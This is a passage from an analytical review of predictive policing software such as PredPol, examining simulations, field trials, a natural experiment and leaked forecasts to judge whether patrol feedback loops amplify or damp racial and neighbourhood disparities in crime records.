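PredPol's founders make a version of this argument. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) accept that a feedback loop in reported crime may be possible, but say it would pull police towards places where residents are calling for them. They add that "pessimism may be warranted" if the inputs changed to arrests or to crimes that depend on police discretion, so the two sides hardly disagree about drug records.

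A second objection was that PredPol trains on crime reports, while the Oakland article referred to arrests. According to HRDAG, the data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports and included drug incidents that led to no arrest. Lum and Isaac had simplified the wording for a general audience. They also argue that if the objection were right, police would have to know about drug crime equally well in every neighbourhood, yet make arrests only in the poor and minority ones. This is a good answer for drug crime, because police discover most of the drug crime they record.

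The third objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may be a poor map of drug crime. Lum and Isaac respond that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. But about a third of the records are for other offenses, including sales, and a map of users' homes is a poor guide to those. Police also record possession where an officer finds the drugs, which may be far from the user's home. And a national survey can't reveal a street market specific to one part of Oakland. The 200-fold contrast therefore probably overstates the error in the police records, though nobody knows by how much.

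Lum and Isaac's better reply is that the second run doesn't depend on the survey. Even if the records start out perfectly representative, adding 20% wherever the software sends police makes them unrepresentative. This is correct, but it follows directly from the 20% rule.

### Skewed forecasts with no patrols at all

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tests the case where every crime record comes from a victim and none from officers' own discoveries, using Bogotá as the example. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes across the city with an aftershock model like PredPol's. They removed some of these crimes to match each district's victimization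 rate, which gave them a "true" crime map, then removed more to match the share of victims in each district who report. They made forecasts from the remaining crimes, using both the aftershock model and a simple moving average.

Both methods predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom report, whatever the actual level of crime. The simulation did not include officers, so it had no feedback.

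If two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, and victims report 60% of them in the first and 30% in the second, the software receives 60 records from the first and 30 from the second. A department that divides its patrols in proportion to these records sends two-thirds of them to the first district. A department that patrols only the top-ranked boxes could send nearly all of its patrols there, since a typical box in the first district outranks a similar box in the second. Patrolling only the top-ranked boxes can therefore turn a moderate error in the data into a large error in where patrols go, even without a feedback loop.

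This error doesn't grow as long as reporting rates stay the same. The fix that Ensign and colleagues proposed for the urn model doesn't correct it, because that fix discards some discovered incidents but leaves victims' reports unchanged.

In his 2018 paper on data bias, Brantingham tested how much misrecorded crime affects the model by removing or adding between 2% and 20% of crimes, to imitate officers who downgrade or upgrade offences. According to Semsar and colleagues, adding 10% moved the model's estimated settings by more than one standard deviation, while removals had to be substantial to have that effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because a box can drop off the day's list when a few of its burglaries are missing, even if the model's settings barely move.

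### The model, the data or the loop

Akpinar and colleagues blame the data, because two quite different forecasting methods went wrong in the same way. Chapman, Ugwudike and colleagues (2022), in *A data-driven analysis of the interplay between criminological theory and predictive policing*, instead blame the theory underlying the model, which holds that offenders choose their targets rationally and that one successful burglary encourages another nearby.

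In an experiment summarised by Semsar and colleagues, Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on three sets of crimes. One was random and spread evenly, another was mostly even but had two hot spots added, and the last came from real records in Kent, England. In the simulation, police went to the ten top-ranked areas each day. After 48 simulated days, all three sets showed clearer hot spots, including the random set, which had no real hot spots. A run on the random data without the feedback produced no hot spots.

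That control run is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. If the formula alone created hot spots, it should have created them without feedback too. Semsar and colleagues also point out that with officers for only ten areas, ten areas must be chosen even if the model scores every area the same, so the hot spots could come from the shortage of officers. Both points suggest selective observation as the cause. To show that the model's theory of crime in particular was responsible, Chapman and colleagues would have needed to keep the feedback and change the formula.

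For *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, researchers simulated a simplified forecasting system to find which conditions start a feedback loop. They varied the true distribution of crime, how often victims and witnesses report it, how police are distributed, and how likely officers are to notice a crime in each neighbourhood. They also compared algorithms and possible repairs. Surveys of crime victims supplied some of the values, such as reporting rates, but they had to assume the true distribution of crime. They found that feedback loops "can easily occur in fully automated settings", as quoted in *EU Fundamental Rights Agency report on AI algorithm biases*, which lists low or uneven reporting, uneven detection and improper use of machine learning among the factors the agency investigated.

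The simulated system is fully automated, so every forecast leads to a patrol, whereas FRA notes that people usually have a meaningful say in where real patrols go. The agency presents the simulation as a study of feedback in general, with policing as the example. In a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, it also warned that a simple computer simulation "cannot reflect reality and all its complexities".

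### Changing the objective in Indianapolis

If the system has the wrong target, another option is to change it. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018) tried this in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, using Indianapolis records of burglary, robbery, car theft and aggravated assault. Mohler and his co-author Brantingham co-founded PredPol.

Fitting the ordinary model means choosing the settings that make the recorded crimes most probable, which is the same as maximising a quantity called the log-likelihood, $L$. The modified version maximises

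$$L - \chi \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

Here $p_m$ is the average share of racial group $m$ living in a flagged square on a given day, and the sum runs over every pair of groups. The number $\chi$ sets the weight of the penalty for unequal patrols, and $\chi = 0$ gives the ordinary model. So that the penalty could have an effect, the researchers let each square's background crime rate depend on its racial make-up as well as its past crime.

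Both versions of the model were trained on 2012 data and used to flag the top 50 squares, each 300 metres across, for every day of 2013. Under the ordinary model, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents received two to four times as much. With the penalty, the three groups received nearly equal patrol per person for robbery and car theft. For assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more than white residents.

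The penalty made the forecasts less accurate. The researchers scored each forecast by dividing the share of crime that occurred in the flagged squares by the share of the city those squares covered. A score of 10 means, for example, that 1% of the city contained 10% of the crime. The ordinary model scored 30% to 250% higher than the penalised version, depending on the crime type, but the penalised version still scored between 6 and just over 15, compared with 1 for choosing squares at random.

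But this test uses recorded crimes. If the records exaggerate crime in minority neighbourhoods, part of the lost accuracy is only a worse match to biased data. If residents there really do suffer more burglaries, the penalty moves police away from victims. Mohler and colleagues make both points and leave later research to determine which applies to a given city. Their experiment also contains no feedback, because the 2013 forecasts never affect the 2013 records. It shows that a different objective produces a different map, which scores worse on the old objective, but not whether the new map would stay fair once patrols began adding to the data.

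### Three hundred days in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues ran the most detailed simulation with a working feedback loop. They also asked whether predictive software is any worse than the crime maps police were already using, a question the Oakland study had left open.

The simulations compared PredPol's formula with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping. Both maps used kernel density estimation, which turns each past crime into a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. One map used crimes from the past month, which is closer to normal police practice, and the other used crimes from the past year.

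The simulation starts on 1 January 2019 with all the crimes recorded before that date. Each day, the program assigns officers to neighbourhoods on the basis of the forecast. Real crimes from the Baltimore database then "happen" in their actual locations, and police learn of some of them in one of two ways. If $k$ officers are in the neighbourhood, they detect a crime with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^k$$

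which is 50% for one officer and 75% for two. Separately, someone reports it with probability 0.4, an average that Semsar and colleagues calculated from national survey data. The next forecast can use only the detected and reported crimes.

The team ran the simulation for 300 days in eight settings. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the reporting probability (0 or 0.4), and the crimes included (all crimes in the database or only aggravated assaults). The team repeated each setting 20 times and averaged the results.

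On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime in six settings, and it spread police most evenly between neighbourhoods in six. Across reporting rates from 0 to 0.6, its accuracy was about 5% higher than the one-year map's and more than a quarter higher than the one-month map's. Its inequality between neighbourhoods was less than half a percent lower than the one-year map's and roughly a tenth lower than the one-month map's. Its racial gaps were about a tenth smaller than the one-year map's but only about 5% smaller than the one-month map's.

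The trends over time were less favourable. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each kind of inequality grew during the simulation.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

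By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was fairer and more accurate in the short run but could end up worse than hot-spot mapping over a longer period. Their conclusion about neighbourhoods is fairly solid, since PredPol's inequality grew much faster than the one-year map's at every reporting rate they tried. For racial gaps, the ranking of the methods by how quickly the gaps grew changed with the reporting rate, and they say they cannot claim the ranking is robust.

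The one-year map's slow drift is consistent with the urn model, in which each day's new records have less effect when the history is long. PredPol had as much history available, but its formula gives more weight to recent crimes.

PredPol's simulated patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods in most settings when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods such as Mount Vernon and Canton when the data covered all crimes. This is probably because White neighbourhoods had a much larger share of total crime than of assaults. Even so, Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations.

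This does not refute the Oakland study, in which Lum and Isaac checked police records against a health survey. Semsar and colleagues treat the records as the complete truth about crime, which they acknowledge is false. They call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of recorded crime. If Baltimore's police had over-recorded crime in Black neighbourhoods before 2019, this method would count the excess as real crime and the extra officers as fair. The simulation also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which excludes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

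The detection rule is also questionable, because one officer somewhere in a neighbourhood will not notice half of its burglaries and assaults. Semsar and colleagues chose the 50% detection rate as a neutral value because no reliable estimate exists. With 40% of crimes reported, adding one officer to a neighbourhood raises the share that police learn about to 70%. That is a 75% increase in records, compared with 20% in Oakland.

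Some of the drift may not come from feedback, because real crime in Baltimore changed between January and October. The study compares the three methods only with one another and has no control run in which patrols don't affect the crime records. Lum and Isaac had such a baseline. Semsar and colleagues recognise that changes in real crime can reverse a trend. In every setting where a racial gap narrowed, patrols had initially favoured one group of neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other, so the gap might have widened again in a longer run.

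### Patrols placed by a generative network

A second 2026 study of Baltimore, Barman and Barman's *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, reports much more dramatic numbers. They trained a generative adversarial network on crime locations. One part of such a network produces artificial examples while the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training continues until the artificial examples resemble the data. Here the artificial examples were coordinates for 60 patrols. In the simulation, an officer within 700 feet of a crime had an 85% chance of detecting it. For Baltimore in 2019, the detection rate for crimes assigned to Black residents averaged 15,714 times the rate for White residents, which they describe as evidence of the runaway dynamic in real city data.

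The study can't show that, because it doesn't simulate a feedback loop. The researchers retrained the network each month on that month's recorded crimes, regardless of what the simulated patrols had detected, so one month's patrols had no effect on the next month's forecast. They list feedback over several rounds as future work.

The ratio is also unstable. It is huge because the detection rate for White residents was close to zero in some months, and the average difference between the two rates was only 1.6 percentage points. The paper's sensitivity tests give a ratio of about 0.09 for the same city and year, with the same 60 officers and 700-foot radius, which means that crimes assigned to White residents were far more likely to be detected. A third experiment on the 2019 data starts from a ratio of 0.51. Barman and Barman insist that the extreme values are not an artefact of model instability,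 but the results change direction between tables, which suggests that they are. The reported number of observations, 264, is also wrong, because the design they describe adds up to 88.

One result may still be useful as a warning. When 30% of the training data was replaced with artificial incidents balanced by race, the detection rate for Black residents rose from 3.4% to 4.9%, and the rate for White residents fell from 6.7% to 1.6%. The gap stayed the same size but reversed direction. However, the baseline varies so much that this could also be noise.

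### If patrols prevent crime

In the Oakland and Baltimore simulations, patrols can find crime but never prevent it. Prevention would counteract the feedback loop, because when a patrol scares off a burglar, there is one less crime report from a victim.

None of these papers calculates how much crime a patrol must prevent to cancel the feedback, but the calculation is simple. If a patrol multiplies the share of crimes that get recorded by $g$ and prevents a fraction $p$ of crimes, the number of records is multiplied by $g(1-p)$. The feedback reinforces itself only if this factor is greater than 1, so the patrol has to prevent at least a fraction $1 - 1/g$ of crimes to cancel it.

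| Assumption about discovery | Increase in records, $g$ | Prevention needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland, 20% more crimes found | 1.20 | 17% |
| Baltimore, one officer, 40% of crimes reported | 1.75 | 43% |
| Baltimore, no crimes reported | No limit | 100% |
| National average, 6 discovered for every 80 reported | 1.075 | 7% |

The last row uses the national figures quoted earlier and is rough, because it attributes all discovered incidents to directed patrols and averages over very different offences. It is still much closer to burglary and car theft than the Baltimore rows are. Brantingham and colleagues report that crime fell by an average of 7.4% in the Los Angeles trial when officers followed the software's maps, though with large uncertainty. An effect of that size could cancel the loop for these offences or reverse it. If the loop reversed, the software would start moving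 police away from the places where they were preventing crime. Drug possession, which hardly anyone reports, is closer to the third row, where deterrence would have to be nearly complete to stop a patrolled area from gaining records faster than an unpatrolled one.

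## Field trials and a natural experiment

The simulations had to assume how much crime a patrol finds, and in Oakland and Baltimore the simulated patrols never prevented any. Field studies can measure whether sending police to a box raises or lowers the number of crimes recorded there, which reflects both detection and prevention. Two experiments assigned forecasts or patrols at random, and a third study used a change in one department's software.

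### One coin toss a day in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's algorithm in three LAPD divisions on 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013. For each shift, a crime analyst in the division placed twenty boxes on a map by hand, and the program placed twenty on another. After both maps were finished, a random number determined which one officers would receive. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew which kind they had.

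The analysts spent up to two hours a day on the task, mostly putting boxes over clusters of recent crime. The program's boxes contained 4.2% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles in the three divisions on the days when officers received them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' boxes on the days when officers received those. The program's lead was smaller in two districts of Kent, England, where officers received neither map and its boxes contained 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst's.

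The trial is better known for its result on prevention. Officers logged the minutes they spent in the boxes, and Mohler and colleagues compared each day's crime count with that day's minutes. With the program's maps, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week out of 58, the 7.4% fall quoted earlier. Given the published standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The analysts' maps showed a fall about half as large, which was not statistically significant. If the two maps were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than 40% of the time. Brantingham and colleagues accept that the trial was too imprecise to show that the program's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' did.

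A more basic difficulty is that the random number determined which map officers received, but not how long they spent following it. Officers went to the boxes when they weren't answering calls, so they would have less time for the boxes on days with many burglaries. Crime would then be higher when patrol time was lower, even if patrols prevented nothing.

Randomisation does protect the comparison between total crime on the program's days and total crime on the analysts' days, and the published counts are almost equal. Foothill had 346 crimes on the program's days and 347 on the analyst's, over 62 days each. Southwest had 981 and 986, over 117 days each. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day and 8.9. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the program's days, but chance alone could move that figure six percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest advantage for the program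 or none. The comparison also does not show how much crime either map prevented, because officers had a map of boxes on every day of the trial.

The researchers had a stake in the results. They included PredPol's co-founders (Mohler and Brantingham), three members of its board of advisers, and two employees of the police forces that took part. The paper discloses these ties.

### Why alternating days hide drift

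The design is poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop because both maps drew on the same crime records. If a patrol adds a theft to the database on Monday, both the analyst and the program can use it on Tuesday. Any skew that built up over the months would appear on both kinds of day and cancel out when the researchers compared them.

Mohler and colleagues considered the related problem that deterrence might last into the next day, and suggested separating the two conditions with buffer days or switching between them weekly. Neither change would be enough to reveal drift, because whole divisions with separate records would each have to use one method for years, and the longest of these trials lasted 239 days.

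In Southwest, 97% of the program's boxes appeared again on the next day's map and 62% were still there after thirty days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's boxes. The program kept sending police back to the same blocks, so any effect of patrols on the records, upward or downward, would accumulate there. Mohler and colleagues propose adding patrol times and locations to the model, the same information the urn model lacks when it goes wrong.

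### Arrests inside the boxes

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the program's maps changed whom police arrested. Across whole divisions, the number of arrests hardly differed between days when officers used the analyst's map and days when they used the program's. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the program's days, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood (after adjusting for an unequal number of days) and from 102 to 208 in Southwest.

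The researchers' explanation is that the program's boxes contained more crime. When they divide arrests by reported crimes, the rate in the program's boxes is about the same as in the analyst's in Southwest (10.7% against 10.3%) and lower in North Hollywood (5.6% against 7.0%) and Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%).

The crime counts behind those rates are puzzling. Brantingham and colleagues count 714 crimes for the program's boxes in Foothill. Mohler and colleagues found only 22 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles in those boxes on the days officers had them, even though those offences made up more than half of all reported crime in Los Angeles. The larger count may cover a longer period, but Brantingham and colleagues do not explain it. The conclusion still holds with the smaller counts. Across the three divisions, the program's boxes had about 1.9 times as many arrests as the analysts'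 boxes, and about 1.9 times as many of those three offences.

The smaller counts, of burglaries and car thefts, are also better denominators for arrests per crime. Victims report most of these offences, so the counts depend less on police. An officer who records an offence without arresting anyone adds to the crime count but not to the arrests, so patrols that generated many such records would make arrests per crime look lower.

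Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between the two maps in the race of the people arrested. If the choice of map had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one they saw would arise 70% of the time across whole divisions and 40% of the time inside the boxes. But there were few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, Black people were 71 of the 102 people arrested in the analyst's boxes (70%) and 158 of the 208 arrested in the program's (76%). Chance could easily produce that six-point rise, but the counts are also compatible with a true rise of 17 points. The trial makes a drastic shift unlikely, but it could have missed a moderate one.

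Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the study also cannot show that either map was fair, because arrests on both kinds of day may already have been biased. Only about 24,000 of the LAPD's roughly 1.5 million contacts with the public each year ended in an arrest, and the study has no data on stops and searches that did not.

The main limitation for studying the feedback loop is that officers spent similar amounts of time in both sets of boxes. The doubling in arrests therefore shows what happens when police patrol busier places. To measure what a patrol adds to the records, we need to compare equally risky places, only some of which police were told to visit.

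### A marked car in Philadelphia

An experiment with a different program, HunchLab, did compare directed patrols with ordinary policing. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly assigned twenty police districts to four groups. The first group carried on as usual. In the second, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call. The third also assigned a marked car to those areas, and the fourth an unmarked car with officers often in plain clothes. The program chose three squares per district for an eight-hour shift each day, and the researchers counted crime in those squares and the adjacent ones. They studied property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter.

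With marked cars, expected property crime was 31% lower than in the control districts, but the 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher. The other kinds of patrol showed no reduction. The areas were too small for a precise estimate. Those in the five control districts had only 68 property crimes in total over 90 days, and even fewer violent crimes. According to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a US Justice Department review of the evidence, the experiment on balance did not have its intended effects.

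The result is weak evidence of prevention, which would damp a feedback loop. The trial also happened to include a little of the randomness needed to repair the urn model. HunchLab's makers had heard from another city that officers were bored with returning to the same places, so the program varied its choice among the highest-scoring squares.

### Forecasts that nobody received

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides some of the most direct evidence on how patrols affect the records. The study covers one American jurisdiction of more than a million people, which Jabri promised not to name. PredPol mapped 24 boxes per district for each shift, and the department told officers to visit them between calls.

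Until 20 November 2019, the general day-shift forecast was based on car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies, assaults and calls reporting shots fired. On that date the department added residential and commercial burglary, and officers began to receive a new set of boxes. PredPol's system kept computing the old set in the background, but officers no longer saw it. Jabri could therefore compare boxes from the old set that officers were told to visit with boxes from the same set that they were not told to visit.

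In simplified form, the model for the number of incidents in box $i$ on shift $t$ is

$$Y_{it} = \beta D_{it} + \delta O_{it} + \xi N_{it} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

$O_{it}$ is 1 if the box is on the old list, $D_{it}$ is 1 if it is on the old list and officers received that list, and $N_{it}$ is 1 if it is on the new list and officers received that list. The controls are the box's usual level of crime, its recent crime, and conditions in the district on that date. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of delivering the forecast, and $\delta$ accounts for the risk that boxes on the list already had. Jabri estimated the equation on 8,224 boxes from 20 May 2019 to 1 March 2020.

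These are the effects per 1,000 boxes on a single day shift. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of delivery | 95% interval | Average in forecast boxes | Input to the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots-fired calls | +0.58 | 0.07 to 1.09 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Serious property and violent crime | −2.91 | −5.81 to −0.01 | 9.35 | Mostly |
| Traffic incidents | +0.78 | −0.06 to 1.62 | 1.68 | No |

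With fewer controls, the estimate drops to 0.51 for shots-fired calls and becomes −3.08 for serious crime. Across the wider area that includes the eight boxes around each forecast box, Jabri also found that serious crime fell, by 4.8 from an average of 25.3, so offenders do not seem to have simply moved to neighboring boxes. The traffic result is weak evidence because its interval includes zero. The shots-fired estimate is significant but suspiciously large, because it exceeds the average number of such calls in the forecast boxes. That would mean hardly anyone there reported gunfire unless police had been sent.

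As a check, Jabri also compared boxes that just made the list with boxes that just missed it, and found a larger fall in serious crime of 5.0 per 1,000 boxes, or 64%. But Jabri could not see PredPol's scores, so the study reconstructed them with a neural network and dropped the boxes that the network misclassified. The standard errors don't account for the uncertainty this adds. A fall of nearly two-thirds is also hard to believe when officers visited the boxes only between calls, so the check supports the direction of the main result more than its size.

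The department did not record where its patrol cars went, so the study measures the effect of delivering a forecast, not the effect of patrolling. Jabri takes the rise in shots-fired calls as confirmation that officers were visiting the boxes. That inference is reasonable, but it uses the same result both as proof that police came and as an effect of their coming. Records from other departments suggest that officers may have skipped most of their boxes. If they did, each visit must have had a much larger effect than the table implies, which makes a fall of almost a third in serious crime harder to believe.

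A second weakness is that officers received the old list from May to November but not from November to March. The controls remove seasonal changes that affect a whole district equally, but busy boxes probably have larger seasonal swings than quiet ones, and $\beta$ could include some of that difference.

### Who was arrested

Jabri also estimated how much the forecast changed arrests for each racial group, as a percentage of the arrests that would have happened without it. For serious violent crime in and around the forecast boxes, arrests of white people fell by 68% and arrests of Black people rose by 24%. The rise alone could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the groups is statistically significant ($p = 0.019$). Inside the boxes alone, arrests fell by 82% for white people and 8% for Black people, with weaker evidence of a difference ($p = 0.085$). Most of the disparity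 in arrests for violent crime therefore comes from police arresting fewer white people.

Traffic arrests show the pattern critics would expect. Arrests of Black people rose, though the evidence for the rise is marginal, and the difference between Black and white people is barely significant ($p = 0.047$). For serious property crime, arrests of both groups fell, with no sign of a racial difference. There were too few arrests of Hispanic people for Jabri to draw a conclusion about them.

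These findings are consistent with the Los Angeles trial. Brantingham and colleagues compared the program's map with an analyst's map, whereas Jabri compared places on the delivered map with similar places not on it. Both Los Angeles maps could have produced the same disparity, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

### Which way the loop turns

In PredPol's published formula, every recorded incident of an input crime adds the same amount to a box's score. The direction of the loop therefore depends on whether delivering a forecast raises or lowers the total number of input records. In Jabri's jurisdiction the rise in shots-fired calls feeds the loop and the fall in serious crime damps it. The sum is

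$$0.58 - 2.91 = -2.33 \text{ records per 1,000 boxes}$$

which is about a quarter of the average total of 9.8. On these estimates, the loop ran backwards. A box that received patrols gathered fewer new records, so its score would tend to fall, until police left and crime recovered.

The estimates are too uncertain to confirm this. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the sum is $\sqrt{0.26^2 + 1.48^2} = 1.50$, and the 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +0.6. The errors may be correlated, since both estimates come from the same boxes, but the interval includes zero even with the correlation that makes it narrowest.

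The serious-crime figure also includes residential and commercial burglaries, which were not yet inputs when officers were receiving the old list, so some of the fall would not have affected that forecast. The sum would be positive only if those burglaries made up more than 80% of the fall. The best guess is still a damped loop, but a weakly amplifying one is possible.

Either way, the effect on most boxes is small. Of the boxes that were on the old list at least once during the study, 83% were on it for 30 or fewer day shifts. Over 30 shifts, the expected change is −0.07 records, far too small to notice amid the ordinary random variation in crime. The effect could build up only in the 6% of boxes that were on the list for more than 100 shifts.

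Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast, because patrols prevent some offences and bring others to light. Police presence adds few records of car theft, which owners mostly report themselves, so the change in records depends mainly on how many thefts the patrols prevent. Running a red light is recorded only if an officer stops the car, so more patrols produce more records unless nearly everyone starts to drive lawfully.

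The break-even calculation for the simulations multiplied the records by $g$ for discovery and by $1-p$ for prevention. Jabri's estimates give the product $g(1-p)$ directly. For serious crime it is about 0.7 or 0.8, depending on whether the published average is read as the level without or with delivered forecasts. For traffic incidents it is between 1.5 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty. This department did not use traffic incidents in its forecasts. If the department had forecast from them alone, its software would have tended to send officers back to where they had already been stopping drivers.

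Shots-fired calls complicate the division between reported and discovered incidents. Many come from residents, which makes them reported incidents, yet the calls rose when police were sent to the area. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to call when officers are nearby, and that officers may phone in shots they hear themselves. In the urn model, patrols do not affect people's willingness to call, which may not hold here. A forecast built only on public reports could therefore still amplify itself if those reports depend on police being nearby.

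Drug possession and disorderly conduct should behave like traffic incidents, since police record most of these offences on their own initiative. Jabri did not estimate the effect on either, but cites earlier research in which larger police forces recorded more low-level offences of this kind, particularly against Black people. The same formula could therefore produce damping feedback in a department that forecasts burglary and amplifying feedback in one that forecasts drug offences.

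Jabri's study examines only the incidents and arrests from a single shift, but its data would permit a more direct test. With the two lists, researchers could test whether delivering a box today changes its chance of being on the list next week or next month. That would cover the first three links of the loop in one measurement. The fourth would remain untested because the data come only from police records.

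## Audits and leaked records of tools that map crime

Jabri's study depended on a change of settings in one department, and nobody there had logged where the patrol cars went. Leaked forecasts and official audits cover dozens of departments over several years. None of those departments assigned patrols at random, so their records are weaker evidence of cause and effect, but they are better evidence of how police ordinarily used the forecasts.

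### Forecasts from an open server

The largest collection became public because PredPol had left a cloud server without a password and a page on the LAPD's website linked to it. Reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo, another technology news site, copied the files in June 2020 and again in January 2021. The server had folders for 70 agencies, including one that forecast oil theft in Venezuela and another that forecast protests in Bahrain. The reporters kept only American police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of forecasts, and removed any forecast dated outside a department's contract. That left 5.9 million forecasts for 38 cities and counties, from February 2018 to January 2021.

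PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete" but agreed that the reports appeared to come from the company's software. His main complaint was that files for at least 20 departments included reports the company had generated for internal tests after those departments stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed these. MacDonald also said that Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts and so received duplicates. The reporters left Jacksonville in because its police did receive the repeat forecasts, but its totals (12,187 forecasts in under two years for one neighbourhood of 1,810 people) are a poor guide to normal use.

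### Who lived in the flagged areas

The reporters counted forecasts in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then took the 5% of block groups with the most forecasts and the 5% with the fewest, and compared the residents of each set with the population of the whole jurisdiction. The table gives the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where each demographic group's share was above average. These are minimum counts, because the census estimates have margins of error.

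| Group | Above average where forecasts were most frequent | Above average where forecasts were least frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Households earning under $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-flagged areas of 27 jurisdictions.

In its conclusion, The Markup combines the first two rows and reports that in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-flagged areas had an above-average share of Black or Latino residents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if forecasts were unrelated to race, each group would be over-represented in roughly half of the jurisdictions, and at least one of the two in roughly three-quarters (28 or 29). The figures for White residents are much harder to explain by chance.

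Across all block groups, the number of forecasts correlated fairly weakly with race and income. The median correlation was −0.26 for the White share of the population and 0.27 for low-income households. Block groups are far larger than PredPol's boxes, which may hide some of the pattern. The reporters could examine single blocks where the population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of 46 mostly White block groups, the forecasts fell most often on blocks with a higher percentage of Black or Latino residents. Some exceptions have a simple explanation, as in Farmers Branch, Texas, where many boxes covered shopping-centre car parks in affluent White neighbourhoods.

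The reporters compared forecasts with census data rather than actual crime rates, so the same pattern could come from biased records or from real differences in how often people become victims. MacDonald attributed it to residents of the flagged areas reporting more crimes. Reporting habits could account for part of the gap. According to government figures that The Markup cites, people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. If a rich area and a poor area had equal crime, the poor area would therefore have about 14% more crimes on record. But in Elgin, Illinois, the software made about 2,900 forecasts for a low-income housing complex called Buena Vista and 154 for a mostly White area four miles away. Even with a daily cut-off that exaggerates small differences in score, a 14% gap in records seems too small to produce a 19-to-1 ratio by itself.

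Buena Vista is also one of the few documented cases in which the results of police attention were used as input to the forecasts. Police made 121 arrests there in less than three years, many for domestic abuse, several on outstanding warrants and a handful for trespassing by people the complex had banned. Elgin's deputy chief, Adam Schuessler, said these incidents went into the algorithm along with 911 calls. Police and experts told The Markup that the crime reports PredPol received generally included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public, which contradicts the company's statement that its information came directly from victims.

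However, Schuessler also said that officers spent so much time at Buena Vista because of a couple of police programmes focused on the complex, not because of the software. If so, police attention influenced the forecasts there without being influenced by them, so there was no feedback loop.

### Arrests on days with and without a forecast

Another result from the 2021 investigation is hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop. Eleven departments together released records of more than 270,000 arrests. In the areas PredPol flagged, police made arrests at the same rate whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. For ten departments, the reporters also compared each block's average weekly arrests with its average weekly forecasts and found no strong correlation in any department.

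Arrests should have risen at least slightly on forecast days even if no officer ever saw the map, because PredPol flags a box partly based on recent crime there. The flat result suggests that arrests depended much more on the place than on the day. The reason is unclear. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, visited the boxes without arresting anyone, or deterred about as many offences as they uncovered. Weekly averages could also hide a modest effect. Flat arrests don't rule out a feedback loop either, because PredPol learns from crime reports, which an officer can add to without making an arrest.

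When the reporters compared places instead of days, they found that the most-flagged block groups in all 11 departments had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Salisbury, Maryland, the rate was nearly seven times as high. The Markup concluded that the algorithm at best reproduced how officers were already policing, and at worst would reinforce those patterns if departments followed its recommendations. The arrest records support the first claim, but the second applies only where departments followed the recommendations, and many apparently didn't.

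### Drug forecasts and the makers' safeguards

Jabri's estimates suggest that the direction of the feedback loop depends heavily on which offences the software forecasts. MacDonald said PredPol advised new clients to leave out offences that lack a clear victim and depend on officers' discretion, such as drug offences, but that adding them later was "up to them". The reporters found four places that used the software to forecast drug crime: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Clovis in California and Piscataway in New Jersey.

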